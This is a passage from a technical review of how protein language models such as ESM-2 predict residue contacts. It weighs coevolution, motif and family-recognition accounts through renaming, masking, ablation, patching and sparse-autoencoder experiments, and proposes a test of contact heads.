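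So attention can represent coevolution, and a model can learn it through masked-residue training. Factored attention has separate position maps for each family, and the researcher chooses which family to train it on. But ESM-2 uses the same parameters for every protein and receives neither an alignment nor a family name. It has to link positions 10 and 60 in one protein, and positions 12 and 85 in another, using only the residues. A model that takes a single sequence must therefore recognise something in it, and the dispute is about what the model then retrieves.

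### Physics, families or motifs

Zhang and colleagues considered whether ESM-2 has learned the physics of folding, stores a separate coevolution model for each protein family, or stores many small ones, each for a pair of interacting motifs (short stretches of sequence that recur in different proteins).

Zhang and colleagues reject the possibility that ESM-2 learned physics, partly because it predicts structure better for proteins with more relatives in its training data, and a model that had learned physics should predict well without them. They also examined 18 isoforms, versions of a protein made when the cell edits the gene's message differently. Each lacks a section from inside a folded domain, so the rest probably cannot keep its usual shape. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, generally predicted that it would. One isoform of myoglobin lacks two helices, yet its predicted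 structure deviates by only 0.81 Å from the same part of the complete protein and exposes the oily residues that the missing helices normally cover.

The isoform test is indirect evidence about ESM-2, because ESMFold adds a component trained on known structures. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no experimental structures for the isoforms. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, made the same kind of error.

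Their evidence that the model stores coevolution comes from the categorical Jacobian, which gives a 20 × 20 table for every pair of positions, as a Potts model does. For 1,431 proteins, they compared these tables with couplings from a linear model of each family's alignment. The correlation increased with the size of ESM-2 and levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. A model that had learned only where contacts usually occur would not be expected to match the couplings amino acid by amino acid.

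Some of the match could reflect general chemistry, since lysine and glutamate attract each other in every family. The fixed value tables worked for 747 families, which suggests that such general preferences might account for much of the match. To measure how much is specific to a family, researchers could test whether each Jacobian table matches the family's own coupling table better than it matches the average coupling table over all contacts in other families.

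### How much of the sequence the model needs

To choose between families and motifs, Zhang and colleagues hid most of a protein and watched when its contacts reappeared. They took two 11-residue segments that ESM-2 predicts to be in contact, masked everything else, then gradually revealed the residues on the outer side of each segment. They used ESM-2's contact head, the attention-based readout supplied with the model. (Despite its name, this is a regression over all the attention heads rather than a single attention head.) They scored recovery as

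recovery = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ²

where aᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of contact with the full sequence and bᵢⱼ is the probability with the masked one. If two pairs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the full sequence, and 0.6 and 0.1 with the masked one, recovery is 0.62/1.45, or 0.43. Zhang and colleagues counted a segment pair as recovered once the score passed 0.5.

| Distance between segment centres | Segment pairs tested | Flanking residues needed on each side for half the pairs to recover | Recovered pairs whose score jumped by more than 0.5 with one more flanking residue |
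|---|---|---|---|
| 15 positions | 4,022 | About 16 | 82% |
| 50 to 100 | 1,273 | 22 | 76% |
| More than 100 | 304 | 30 | 64% |

Even for the most distant segments, ESM-2 recovered half the pairs with 82 residues visible, in proteins of 200 to 600 residues. Revealing the residues flanking the segments was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random when the segments were close together, and about 2.5 times as effective when they were far apart. A model that had to identify the whole fold should benefit from residues scattered along the chain, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 recognises local motifs and looks up how they pair.

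The sudden jumps fit this account. In a starch-binding protein, the contact head predicted no contacts between two helices when 13 flanking residues were visible on each side, and the complete pattern when 14 were visible. If the model only accumulated evidence from each new residue, the contacts should reappear more gradually. But the contact head's logistic curve would sharpen any transition, so the change inside the model may be less abrupt than the change in the predictions.

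Zhang and colleagues support the idea of shared motifs by estimating how many parameters it would take to store the couplings. A full set for 20,000 families, averaging 256 residues each, would require 261 billion. Storing only the couplings for pairs in contact, assuming at most four contacts per residue, would require about 4 billion, close to the size beyond which ESM-2 improves little. That match may be a coincidence. The 650-million-parameter version predicts contacts almost as well as the 3-billion version, so the models must compress the information further or store it in some other form.

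### Motifs that help to identify a family

Zhang and colleagues point out that the masking experiments don't rule out recognition of whole families. An 11-residue segment with 30 flanking residues is a continuous stretch of 41, and two such stretches may be enough to identify a family. In some cases the contact head also predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still masked. Those residues were hidden from the model, so the predictions must have come from a larger pattern triggered by the visible residues.

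In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues studied what changes inside the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 when its recovery score jumps. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features out of thousands, in the hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing. In the protein MetXA, revealing two more residues raised the recovery score from 0.02 to 0.58. The team ran the model with those two residues revealed, reset features to the values they had when the residues were hidden, and measured how much the score fell.

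In layer 4, the important features included some that respond to very short motifs, such as an isoleucine two places further along the chain. In layers 8 and 12, they included features that respond to whole protein domains. Resetting the domain features removed 47% of the recovery that the autoencoder's features could account for in layer 8, and 38% in layer 12. Resetting the motif features altered the domain features, which reduced the recovery. ESM-2 therefore seems to identify the type of domain from short motifs and then use that to predict the contacts.

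Most of the effect in layers 8 and 12 came from features for domains that MetXA is not known to contain, so these features don't simply label MetXA's own family. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. They found the same two steps in a second protein, but they chose both proteins for their sudden jumps, so the model may process other proteins differently.

### Renaming all twenty amino acids

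In a different kind of test, Batra and Keluskar replace each amino acid's letter with another, using the same replacements at every position of every sequence in a family. In the imaginary family where positions 10 and 60 hold lysine and glutamate, suppose lysine becomes tryptophan and glutamate becomes glycine. Then 480 sequences have tryptophan at position 10 and glycine at position 60, 480 have the reverse, 20 have tryptophan at both, and 20 have glycine at both. The mutual information is still 0.76 bits, because it depends on how often each combination occurs, not on which letters are in it.

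A method that uses only these statistics should predict the same contacts as before. Batra and Keluskar prove that a Potts model does, if one refits it to the renamed alignment. Write π(a) for the new letter that replaces a. Take the Potts model fitted to the original alignment, and build a second model by moving every entry to its new letters:

hᵢ′(π(a)) = hᵢ(a) and eᵢⱼ′(π(a), π(b)) = eᵢⱼ(a, b)

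The second model gives each renamed sequence the same probability that the first gave the original, so it fits the renamed alignment equally well. Fitting also penalizes large entries, but the penalty depends only on the sum of their squares, so rearranging the entries doesn't change it.

The second model is the best fit to the renamed alignment. If another model fit better, reversing the renaming would turn it into a model that fits the original alignment better than the best fit, which is impossible. A pair's contact score depends on the squared entries in its centred table but not on their order, so both models give the same contact map, even after the average product correction.

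The proof requires the penalty to treat all amino acids equally and the gap symbol to keep its own letter. When Batra and Keluskar broke either condition, the scores changed. When both conditions were met, a version of the Potts method with an exact solution returned the same contacts in all 136 runs. An iterative fit on ubiquitin returned the same top L/2 pairs when it started from zero, and 97% of them when it started from random values.

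### The language models' contact maps

For the language models, Batra and Keluskar measured overlap, the fraction of a model's top L/2 pairs that it still predicts after the renaming. They used pairs at least 12 positions apart because the proteins are short. Some renamings were random, while others swapped letters only within groups of similar amino acids, such as the positively charged lysine and arginine, or the oily isoleucine, valine, leucine and methionine. Five amino acids kept their letters in these swaps because they have no similar partner.

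| Model and readout | Proteins | Overlap, all 20 letters renamed at random | Overlap, swaps among similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million), categorical Jacobian | 9 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| ESM-2 (650 million), contact head | 9 | 0.028 | 0.793 |
| MSA Transformer | 4 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY (120 million) | 3 | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | Varies | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Picking pairs at random in the nine proteins would give an overlap of about 0.018, so ESM-2 keeps nothing recognisable of its original map. The contact head's result is the most relevant to attention because the head takes its scores from the attention maps. Renaming the amino acids moves the attention away from the original contacts.

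The new predictions are also mostly wrong. On ubiquitin, the precision of ESM-2's map fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316. Larger models were no more robust to random renaming. Across five sizes of ESM-2, tested on four proteins, the overlap after renaming was 0.042 for the smallest and 0.035 for the largest. Larger models did tolerate swaps among similar amino acids better.

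Renaming only ten letters at random reduced ESM-2's overlap to 0.100, so the number of letters changed doesn't explain the difference between the swaps among similar amino acids (15 letters) and the random renaming (20 letters).

The number of altered residues does not explain the loss of contacts either. Batra and Keluskar replaced amino acids with similar ones at 76 of the 104 positions in cytochrome c, and ESM-2 kept about 70% of its contacts. When they put randomly chosen amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 kept 1.3%. The result depends on which amino acids replace the originals, which Batra and Keluskar call "alphabet anchoring".

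However, swapping in similar amino acids does not always preserve the contact map. In a 56-residue domain of protein G, ESM-2 kept only two of its 28 contacts (7%) after the swaps. Proteins therefore vary widely around the average of 0.655, and nine short, single-domain proteins are too few to show how common such exceptions are. The collapse after random renaming is better established because it happened in all nine.

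### Whether the renamed proteins are just unfamiliar

A randomly renamed protein is unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to coevolution. Batra and Keluskar address this with the log-likelihood, which measures the probability the model assigns to the residues in a sequence. If unfamiliarity caused the collapse, the overlap should fall as the log-likelihood falls.

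The overlap largely follows the log-likelihood, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the drop in log-likelihood and the overlap. But when they renamed more letters at random, the log-likelihood stopped falling after six letters, while the overlap kept falling from 0.354 to 0.015. When they swapped similar amino acids, the log-likelihood kept falling, but the overlap stayed above 0.65. The drop in log-likelihood accounted for 49% of the variation in overlap, and adding the type of renaming raised this to 62%. They conclude that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the fall in overlap.

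This argument assumes that log-likelihood is a good measure of unfamiliarity, which is doubtful for heavily altered sequences. Once a model's predictions for a sequence are very poor, further changes can hardly make them worse, so log-likelihood levels off even if the sequence keeps moving away from the training data. Batra and Keluskar also computed log-likelihood with every residue visible. The model could then partly copy its input, which would make unfamiliar sequences look more familiar.

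Another of their results suggests that renaming disables the model more generally. They used ESM-2 to predict the effects of single mutations in 11 sets of laboratory measurements. Random renaming lowered the rank correlation with the measurements by 0.52 on average, while swaps among similar amino acids lowered it by 0.19. A simple table of how often each amino acid occurs at each position can predict some of these effects without any information about pairs, and renaming did not change its predictions. Renaming apparently impairs ESM-2's use of information about single positions as well as pairs, so the collapse is not specific to coevolution.

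A real chain with tryptophan in place of every lysine, and similar replacements throughout, would almost certainly not fold like ubiquitin, so a model that stops predicting ubiquitin's contacts for it may be more accurate. The test counts this as a failure because it treats amino acids as arbitrary symbols, as a Potts model does.

### Whether a store of true couplings would pass

A program could store a correctly fitted Potts model for each of 20,000 protein families, compare the residues of an input sequence with each family, and return the contacts of the closest match. All its information about contacts would come from coevolution. If the amino acids in ubiquitin were randomly renamed, the program would find no good match, return the wrong contacts, and score close to chance. If the renaming swapped only similar amino acids, the sequence would look like a distant relative of ubiquitin,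 and the program would probably still find the right family.

Batra and Keluskar found this pattern in ESM-2, so their result cannot show whether the model lacks coevolution statistics or stores them and retrieves them by recognising residues. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed this kind of retrieval, based on motifs rather than whole families.

A Potts model skips the recognition step because a researcher has already chosen the protein family and supplied the alignment. Its couplings do not depend on the input sequence, so a Potts model fitted to ubiquitin would return ubiquitin's contacts for any input without refitting.

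The Potts model has a further advantage because it is refitted after the renaming, while ESM-2 is not retrained. The proof that the Potts model passes moves its parameters to the new letters, and the same can be done with ESM-2, which uses learned parameters to convert each letter to a vector at the start and to score each letter at the end. If tryptophan received lysine's parameters, and so on for all twenty amino acids, ESM-2 would process the renamed ubiquitin exactly as it processed the original, with identical attention weights. Retraining ESM-2 on a consistently renamed database should produce an equivalent model, apart from random differences between training runs, because an untrained network has no information about what each letter represents. Batra and Keluskar did not test retrained models, and they acknowledge that one might pass.

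ESM-2 does not infer coevolution from its input, since a single sequence has no alignment columns to compare. But the renaming test does not show that ESM-2 never learned coevolution during training. The model trained on millions of related sequences and no structures, so any information it has about the contacts of a particular family must come from patterns in those sequences. Its Jacobian tables also resemble the couplings of a coevolution model.

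The model could still be using general rules that apply across protein families, such as hydrophobic stretches packing together or neighbouring strands lining up. Such rules would also hold when similar amino acids are swapped. But they would not explain why accuracy depends so heavily on how many relatives a protein has in the training data, so they probably don't account for most of the signal.

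Thorstenson found that precision drops on unfamiliar proteins, and Batra and Keluskar also take this as a sign that the models rely on particular letters. But Gremlin, which uses only coevolution, does much worse on difficult proteins too, so the drop does not show which explanation is right.

### A model that receives the alignment

Missing information could explain ESM-2's failure, but the MSA Transformer takes a whole alignment as input, which makes it a better test of inference. Batra and Keluskar gave it the same renamed alignments as the Potts model, so it had all the coevolution statistics. After random renaming, it still kept only 0.147 of its original contacts. A model that could extract covariation regardless of the letters involved would have kept nearly all of them.

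The renaming result still does not show that the MSA Transformer ignores coevolution. Its developers had tested it by destroying either the covariation or the sequence patterns in its input, and concluded that it uses both. The model may have learned to detect covariation only between particular amino acids. Two columns that alternate between lysine and glutamate are a common sign of contact in natural proteins, and an attention head could learn to respond to that pattern. After the renaming, the columns alternate between tryptophan and glycine, which rarely happens in nature, and the head might not respond. Such a model would be inferring coevolution from its input, but only for familiar pairs of amino acids.

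The remaining overlap of 0.147 is roughly seven times what random picks would give in these four families, about 0.02. Some of it may come from covariation that the model detects regardless of which letters are used. Some may instead reflect general expectations about contact maps, such as more contacts between residues that are fairly close in the chain. Shuffling the residues within each column of Batra and Keluskar's renamed alignments could separate the two, because it would remove the covariation and change nothing else about the columns. If the overlap then fell to the level of chance, the model must have been using covariation between letters that had not covaried that way in its training data.

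A more ambitious experiment would train a model like the MSA Transformer with a new random renaming of the amino acid letters for each alignment. The letters would then have no fixed meaning, and the model could predict contacts only from the statistics of that alignment. The difference between its precision and the ordinary model's would estimate how much the ordinary model gains from amino acid identities.

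## Whether the model depends on its contact heads

ESM-2's attention maps mark contacts, but these maps may matter little for the task the model was trained on, which is filling in hidden residues. The direct test is to disable the contact heads and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting hidden residues. No published study seems to have done this in ESM-2, ESM Cambrian or ProtT5. Researchers have intervened on other attention heads, some of which turned out to be essential, and on other parts of protein models, but none of these experiments isolates the contact heads.

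The way attention heads are trained suggests that contact heads have some effect on the model's predictions. Training adjusts a head's query and key matrices according to how a change in its attention weights would affect the predictions. If the head's output never affected them, training would not steer its attention towards contacts. A head that marks contacts precisely has therefore almost certainly influenced the predictions at some point in training. Its influence in the finished model could still be small, and other heads might be able to replace it.

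ESM-2's prediction for a residue also depends on the residues it touches. Bigge, Cheveralls and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Paired residue prediction dependencies in ESM2* that the predicted probabilities for different residues affect each other in a pattern that resembles the contact map. The categorical Jacobian relies on a similar effect. Some heads must carry these effects from one position to another, but they need not be the contact heads. Bigge and colleagues saw a weaker pattern in larger models, even though larger models give more precise contact maps. Perhaps larger models infer more from the protein family as a whole and so depend less on any one contacting residue.

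### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a prediction if removing it spoils the prediction. It is sufficient if it can produce the prediction without the rest of the model's normal activity. Researchers test necessity by ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with the output of another head. Using zeros can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, so the damage may exaggerate the head's importance. Activation patching instead copies a component's activity from the model's run on one input into its run on another and measures whether the prediction changes to match.

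Disabling any group of heads may do damage, so the result needs a comparison with random heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a text model. Zeroing the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems lowered performance by 41%, and replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36%. Disabling five random heads lowered it by 6%, so the choice of heads mattered far more than the method of ablation.

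For contact heads, the random heads used as a control should come from the same layers. The best contact heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 are concentrated in its last few layers, so random heads drawn from the whole model would mostly be earlier ones, and any difference between them and the contact heads could be due to depth. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes a similar control for text models, with random heads drawn from specified layers.

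Researchers should also disable contact heads as a group. If two heads provide the same information, removing only one may change nothing because the other still provides it. Such overlap is likely because contact heads detect many of the same contacts, which is why averaging them improves the map.

### Two heads that predict the first residue

The clearest tests of individual heads concern a much simpler prediction. When a protein's first amino acid is hidden, protein language models predict methionine, the amino acid with which cells start building nearly every protein. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced this prediction through the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers and 8 million parameters.

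They zeroed each head of the last layer in turn, at the hidden position only. Removing head 8 broke the methionine prediction in about 65% of sequences, and removing any other head had a negligible effect. Removing all of the layer's attention broke the prediction in 91%. Head 8 is therefore necessary for most sequences, although other heads in the layer can evidently make up for its loss in some.

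They then tested which heads were enough to restore the prediction.

| Heads restored | Sequences with methionine predicted |
|---|---|
| Head 8 of layer 6 | 5% |
| Head 8 of layer 1 | 50% |
| Both, with their separate outputs simply added | 15% |
| Both, working together in the network | 100% |

The heads succeed together because the layer 1 head helps build the query that the layer 6 head uses. A contact head could likewise appear useless when tested alone but be essential in combination with earlier heads.

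The layer 6 head attends almost exclusively to the marker at the start of the sequence. Blocking only that attention did nearly as much damage as removing the whole head, so the model depends on this head's large weight on the marker.

When Jedryszek and Crook extended the ablation from the hidden position to every position, the early-layer blocks that process each position separately also became necessary. The essential components, when isolated, predicted methionine at 41% of the internal positions tested, compared with none in the full model. Other parts of the model normally outweigh the methionine signal there. Components that pass a sufficiency test can therefore make the same prediction at positions where it is wrong.

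### Heads that copy from a repeated segment

Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with differences. If one copy has a hidden residue, a model can look up the matching residue in the other. *Induction Meets Biology* examines how ESM-3 and the 600-million-parameter ESM Cambrian do this. The researchers ran each sequence alongside an altered version, in which similar amino acids replaced all those in the intact copy. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of heads and other components that preserves the correct prediction when everything else takes its activity from the altered sequence. They scored each circuit by

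faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_altered) / (L_full − L_altered)

where L is the average log-probability of the correct residue. If L is −0.1 for the full model, −3.1 when all components take their activity from the altered sequence and −0.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.6/3.0, or 87%.

In ESM-3, circuits passed 85% with about 14% of the components when the copies were identical and about 17% when they differed. For differing copies, repeated searches consistently selected 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads and 102 of ESM Cambrian's 648. Of the 149 ESM-3 heads, 99 attend mainly to fixed relative positions and 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend from the hidden residue to its counterpart in the other copy and raise the probability of the residue there.

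Induction heads show that attention between distant residues can drive a protein model's predictions, but the two residues need not be in contact. ESM-3 was right 99.8% of the time on random amino-acid sequences with a repeated segment, and these sequences have no evolved fold. The study covers only examples that the models predicted correctly, and its importance scores are gradient-based approximations.

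The same design could test contact heads. The altered sequence would change the hidden residue's contact partners instead of its counterpart in a repeat.

### Heads that match known biology but can be removed

How well a head matches known biology is a poor guide to its importance, at least in one neighbouring field. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied scGPT and Geneformer, transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Some of their attention heads link genes known to regulate each other, much as contact heads link residues that touch.

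Kendiukhov disabled the heads that agreed best with a database of known gene regulation, then tested how well the attention-based scores predicted which genes respond to perturbing another gene. None of the three kinds of intervention made the predictions worse. Kendiukhov confirmed that the interventions had substantially changed the models' internal activity and, in a separate test on artificial data, that the evaluation could detect a regulatory signal when one was present.

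The comparison with proteins is loose. These models were not trained to predict responses to perturbation, and most of the task can be done without them. The variance of a gene's activity predicted responses with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for attention. Contact heads might matter much more for filling in hidden residues, the task protein models were trained on. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a head matters to the model because its attention matches contacts well.

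In *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a summary of the same project, Kendiukhov adds that activation patching in these models has a large bias because the effects of separate components are not additive. This undermines rankings that score components one at a time.

### Replacing a layer's state with an average

Thorstenson looked for the depth at which contact information arises in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. The experiment replaces the vectors at all positions in a chosen layer with an average vector computed from other proteins, then measures the precision of the categorical Jacobian on the 200 benchmark proteins. The main version also replaces the vectors in every later layer.

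| Replacement starts at | Long-range precision at L/2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.733 | |
| Layer 32 | 0.680 | 5.3 points |
| Layer 28 | 0.670 | 6.3 points |
| Layer 24 | 0.659 | 7.4 points |
| Layer 16 | 0.605 | 12.8 points |

Precision fell as the replacement started earlier, with no sudden drop at any depth. Replacing the state at layer 16 or 32 alone gave nearly the same results as continuing the replacement in later layers. Thorstenson concludes that the model builds up contact information gradually instead of computing it in one layer.

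However, the reported precision does not fit the description of the method. Replacing the vectors at all positions with the same average would remove all information about the input sequence. Substituting a residue could then not change any later prediction, so the Jacobian would contain only zeros and precision should drop to the chance level of a few per cent. Precision never fell below 0.60, so a good deal of sequence information must have survived the replacement. Without knowing what survived, it is hard to say what the losses measure.

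The loss of about six points does not reliably show that the effects of substitutions mostly reach the output without passing through the contact heads, because the information that survived the replacement could have passed through those heads too. Thorstenson found that choosing heads only from layers 28 to 32 gives a map almost as precise as choosing from the whole model. The loss would count against the contact heads if the replacement had removed the input to the heads in those layers.

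Even a clean version of the experiment would not isolate the effect of the heads. A layer's state combines the outputs of all earlier heads with those of the blocks between them, so replacing it disables both. The Jacobian's precision also depends only on how pairs rank. If an ablation halved the effect of every substitution, the ranking and the precision would stay the same, even though the model had become much less responsive to contacting residues.

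### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to study the model through features instead of heads. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained them on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2, using 5 million protein sequences. The autoencoders expanded each vector of 320 numbers into 10,240 features, of which only a few should be active at a time. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), the thousands of interpretable features found this way include some for binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both generic features and features specific to its family, which fits the evidence that the model recognises both motifs and families.

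In more recent work on larger models, GPT-5 agents described 16,384 features of ESM Cambrian and assigned 3,096 of them to structural motifs, 2,254 to domains and 269 to sequence motifs. These labels summarise where a feature is active, but they do not establish that the model's predictions depend on it. Nainani and colleagues make the same point about the earlier studies, whose evidence they call descriptive.

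Nainani and colleagues did intervene by resetting features to the values they had when a few crucial residues were hidden. Testing more than ten million combinations of feature and position separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's effect on contact recovery from gradients. They kept only the most important combinations and reset the others. To preserve 70% of the contact recovery, 2,401 combinations (0.022%) were enough in the enzyme MetXA, and 1,801 (0.015%) in a yeast enzyme that untangles DNA.

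These percentages make the mechanism look simpler than it is. An autoencoder does not reproduce the model's vectors exactly, and the researchers added the difference back in. In layer 8 of the yeast enzyme's run, recovery was still 0.59, close to the target of 0.60, after they reset every feature, so nearly all the necessary information was in the difference, which the features do not describe.

Their outcome measure is also the contact map that ESM-2's standard readout computes from the attention maps. The experiment therefore shows which features the attention to contacts depends on, but it does not test whether predictions of hidden residues depend on that attention. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) has the same limitation. In the smallest ESM-2, weakening a layer-4 feature linked to local geometry changed the predicted contacts roughly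 in proportion to the amount of weakening.

Other interventions measure different outputs:

- Parsan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the categorical Jacobian to check whether autoencoders preserve contact information, and found that those trained on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 did much better than those trained on smaller models. The autoencoder for the larger model came after its last layer, where no attention remains, so the result concerns information that has already reached the output. They also changed features to make ESMFold predict a more exposed structure from the same sequence.
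- *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* finds circuits in ESM-2 that use less than 1% of the features and keep up to 79% of the model's accuracy, but on classifying protein families and predicting function.
- *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) tries to transfer a hairpin, two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn, between proteins in ESMFold. Copying activity within ESM-2 did not do this reliably. Copying it within the folding trunk, which processes ESM-2's output before a separate module builds the structure, worked in about 40% of cases.

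### Mutating the residues a classifier relies on

Intervening on a model's input is easier than intervening on its heads. The attention maps of BCRInsight, the antibody model of Zhao and colleagues, only show where attention coincides with binding sites. But for a version of the model that predicts which type of B cell an antibody came from, Zhao and colleagues also identified the residues that affect the prediction and then mutated them in the input.

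They ranked the residues by integrated gradients. For an output f, an input x and a neutral baseline x′, the score of input i is

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, 2 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Each input gets a score of 3, and the scores add up to the output, 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the endpoint would give each a score of 6, for a total of 12, twice the output.

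Zhao and colleagues used vectors of zeros as the baseline, approximated the integral in 200 steps, and examined the top tenth of the scores. The third CDR of the heavy chain had the highest total score for every cell type. The antibody's class, which is part of the model's input, also scored highly for naive cells, which have not yet met an antigen, and for plasma cells, which secrete antibodies. The classifier's predictions therefore depend partly on the class label, not only on the residues.

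The scores alone are not conclusive because they depend on the baseline. Hunklinger and Ferruz warn that the choice of baseline can be crucial, and a vector of zeros does not correspond to any amino acid. Mutation avoids this problem by using real amino acids. Zhao and colleagues replaced each top-ranked residue with each of the 19 other amino acids, did the same at an equal number of random positions, and ran the mutants through the classifier. Mutations at the top-ranked positions lowered the probability of the original cell type 3.4 times as often as mutations at random positions.

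This is much better evidence about the model than an attention heatmap, because it compares the model's output before and after a change. The top-ranked residues are concentrated in the third CDR, so a stricter test would compare them with random positions from the same loop, to show whether the ranking identifies particular residues or just the region. The figure of 3.4 is also based on how often the probability fell, not how far.

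Zhao and colleagues also call the residues "functional determinants of B-cell identity", although they acknowledge that the analysis is purely computational. The experiment does not support that claim. A memory B cell has already responded to an antigen, and its antibody often carries mutations acquired during that response. The classifier can use those mutations as signs of the cell's history. Reversing one in a sequence file may change the classifier's output, but reversing it in a living memory cell would not make the cell naive. Showing that a residue affects cell type would require changing it in real cells.

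The mutation test identifies influential inputs, but their influence could reach the output through any combination of attention heads, so the test doesn't show which heads the classifier uses either.

### How to test the contact heads

An experiment on ESM-2 could combine the strengths of these designs. Researchers would choose ten contact heads using one set of proteins, then hide residues in another set and measure how accurately the model predicts them with those heads disabled. They would repeat the test many times, disabling ten random heads from the same layers instead. They would also score residues with and without long-range contacts separately, since contact heads should matter mainly for residues that have them.

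| Heads disabled | Loss of accuracy, residues with long-range contacts | Loss of accuracy, other residues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten contact heads | 6.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

Removing the contact heads causes a loss 4.5 points larger than removing random heads at residues with long-range contacts, but no larger at other residues. That would be strong evidence that the model needs the contact heads for the residues they should help with. If the loss were about the same for both sets of heads and both groups of residues, the model would not need the contact heads for this task, however precise their contact maps.

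Patching could then measure how much of a partner's influence passes through the contact heads. In the imaginary family with lysine and glutamate at positions 10 and 60, suppose residue 10 is hidden. With glutamate at position 60, the model's logit for lysine minus its logit for glutamate should be about +3.2, since lysine is right 480 times out of 500. With lysine at position 60, the difference should be about −3.2. Researchers would run the sequence with glutamate at position 60, but copy in the contact heads' outputs at position 10 from the run with lysine. If the difference moved from +3.2 to −1.6, the heads would account for 4.8 of the 6.4 change, or 75%. If it stayed near +3.2, the information would be reaching the prediction through other parts of the model.

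Disabling or patching a head changes its whole output, so neither experiment quite tests the attention weights themselves. To test them, researchers could keep a contact head's value vectors unchanged and move its large weights from contacting residues to non-contacting ones at a similar distance along the chain. If this reduced accuracy more than moving the weights of other heads did, it would show that the model depends on where the contact heads attend.
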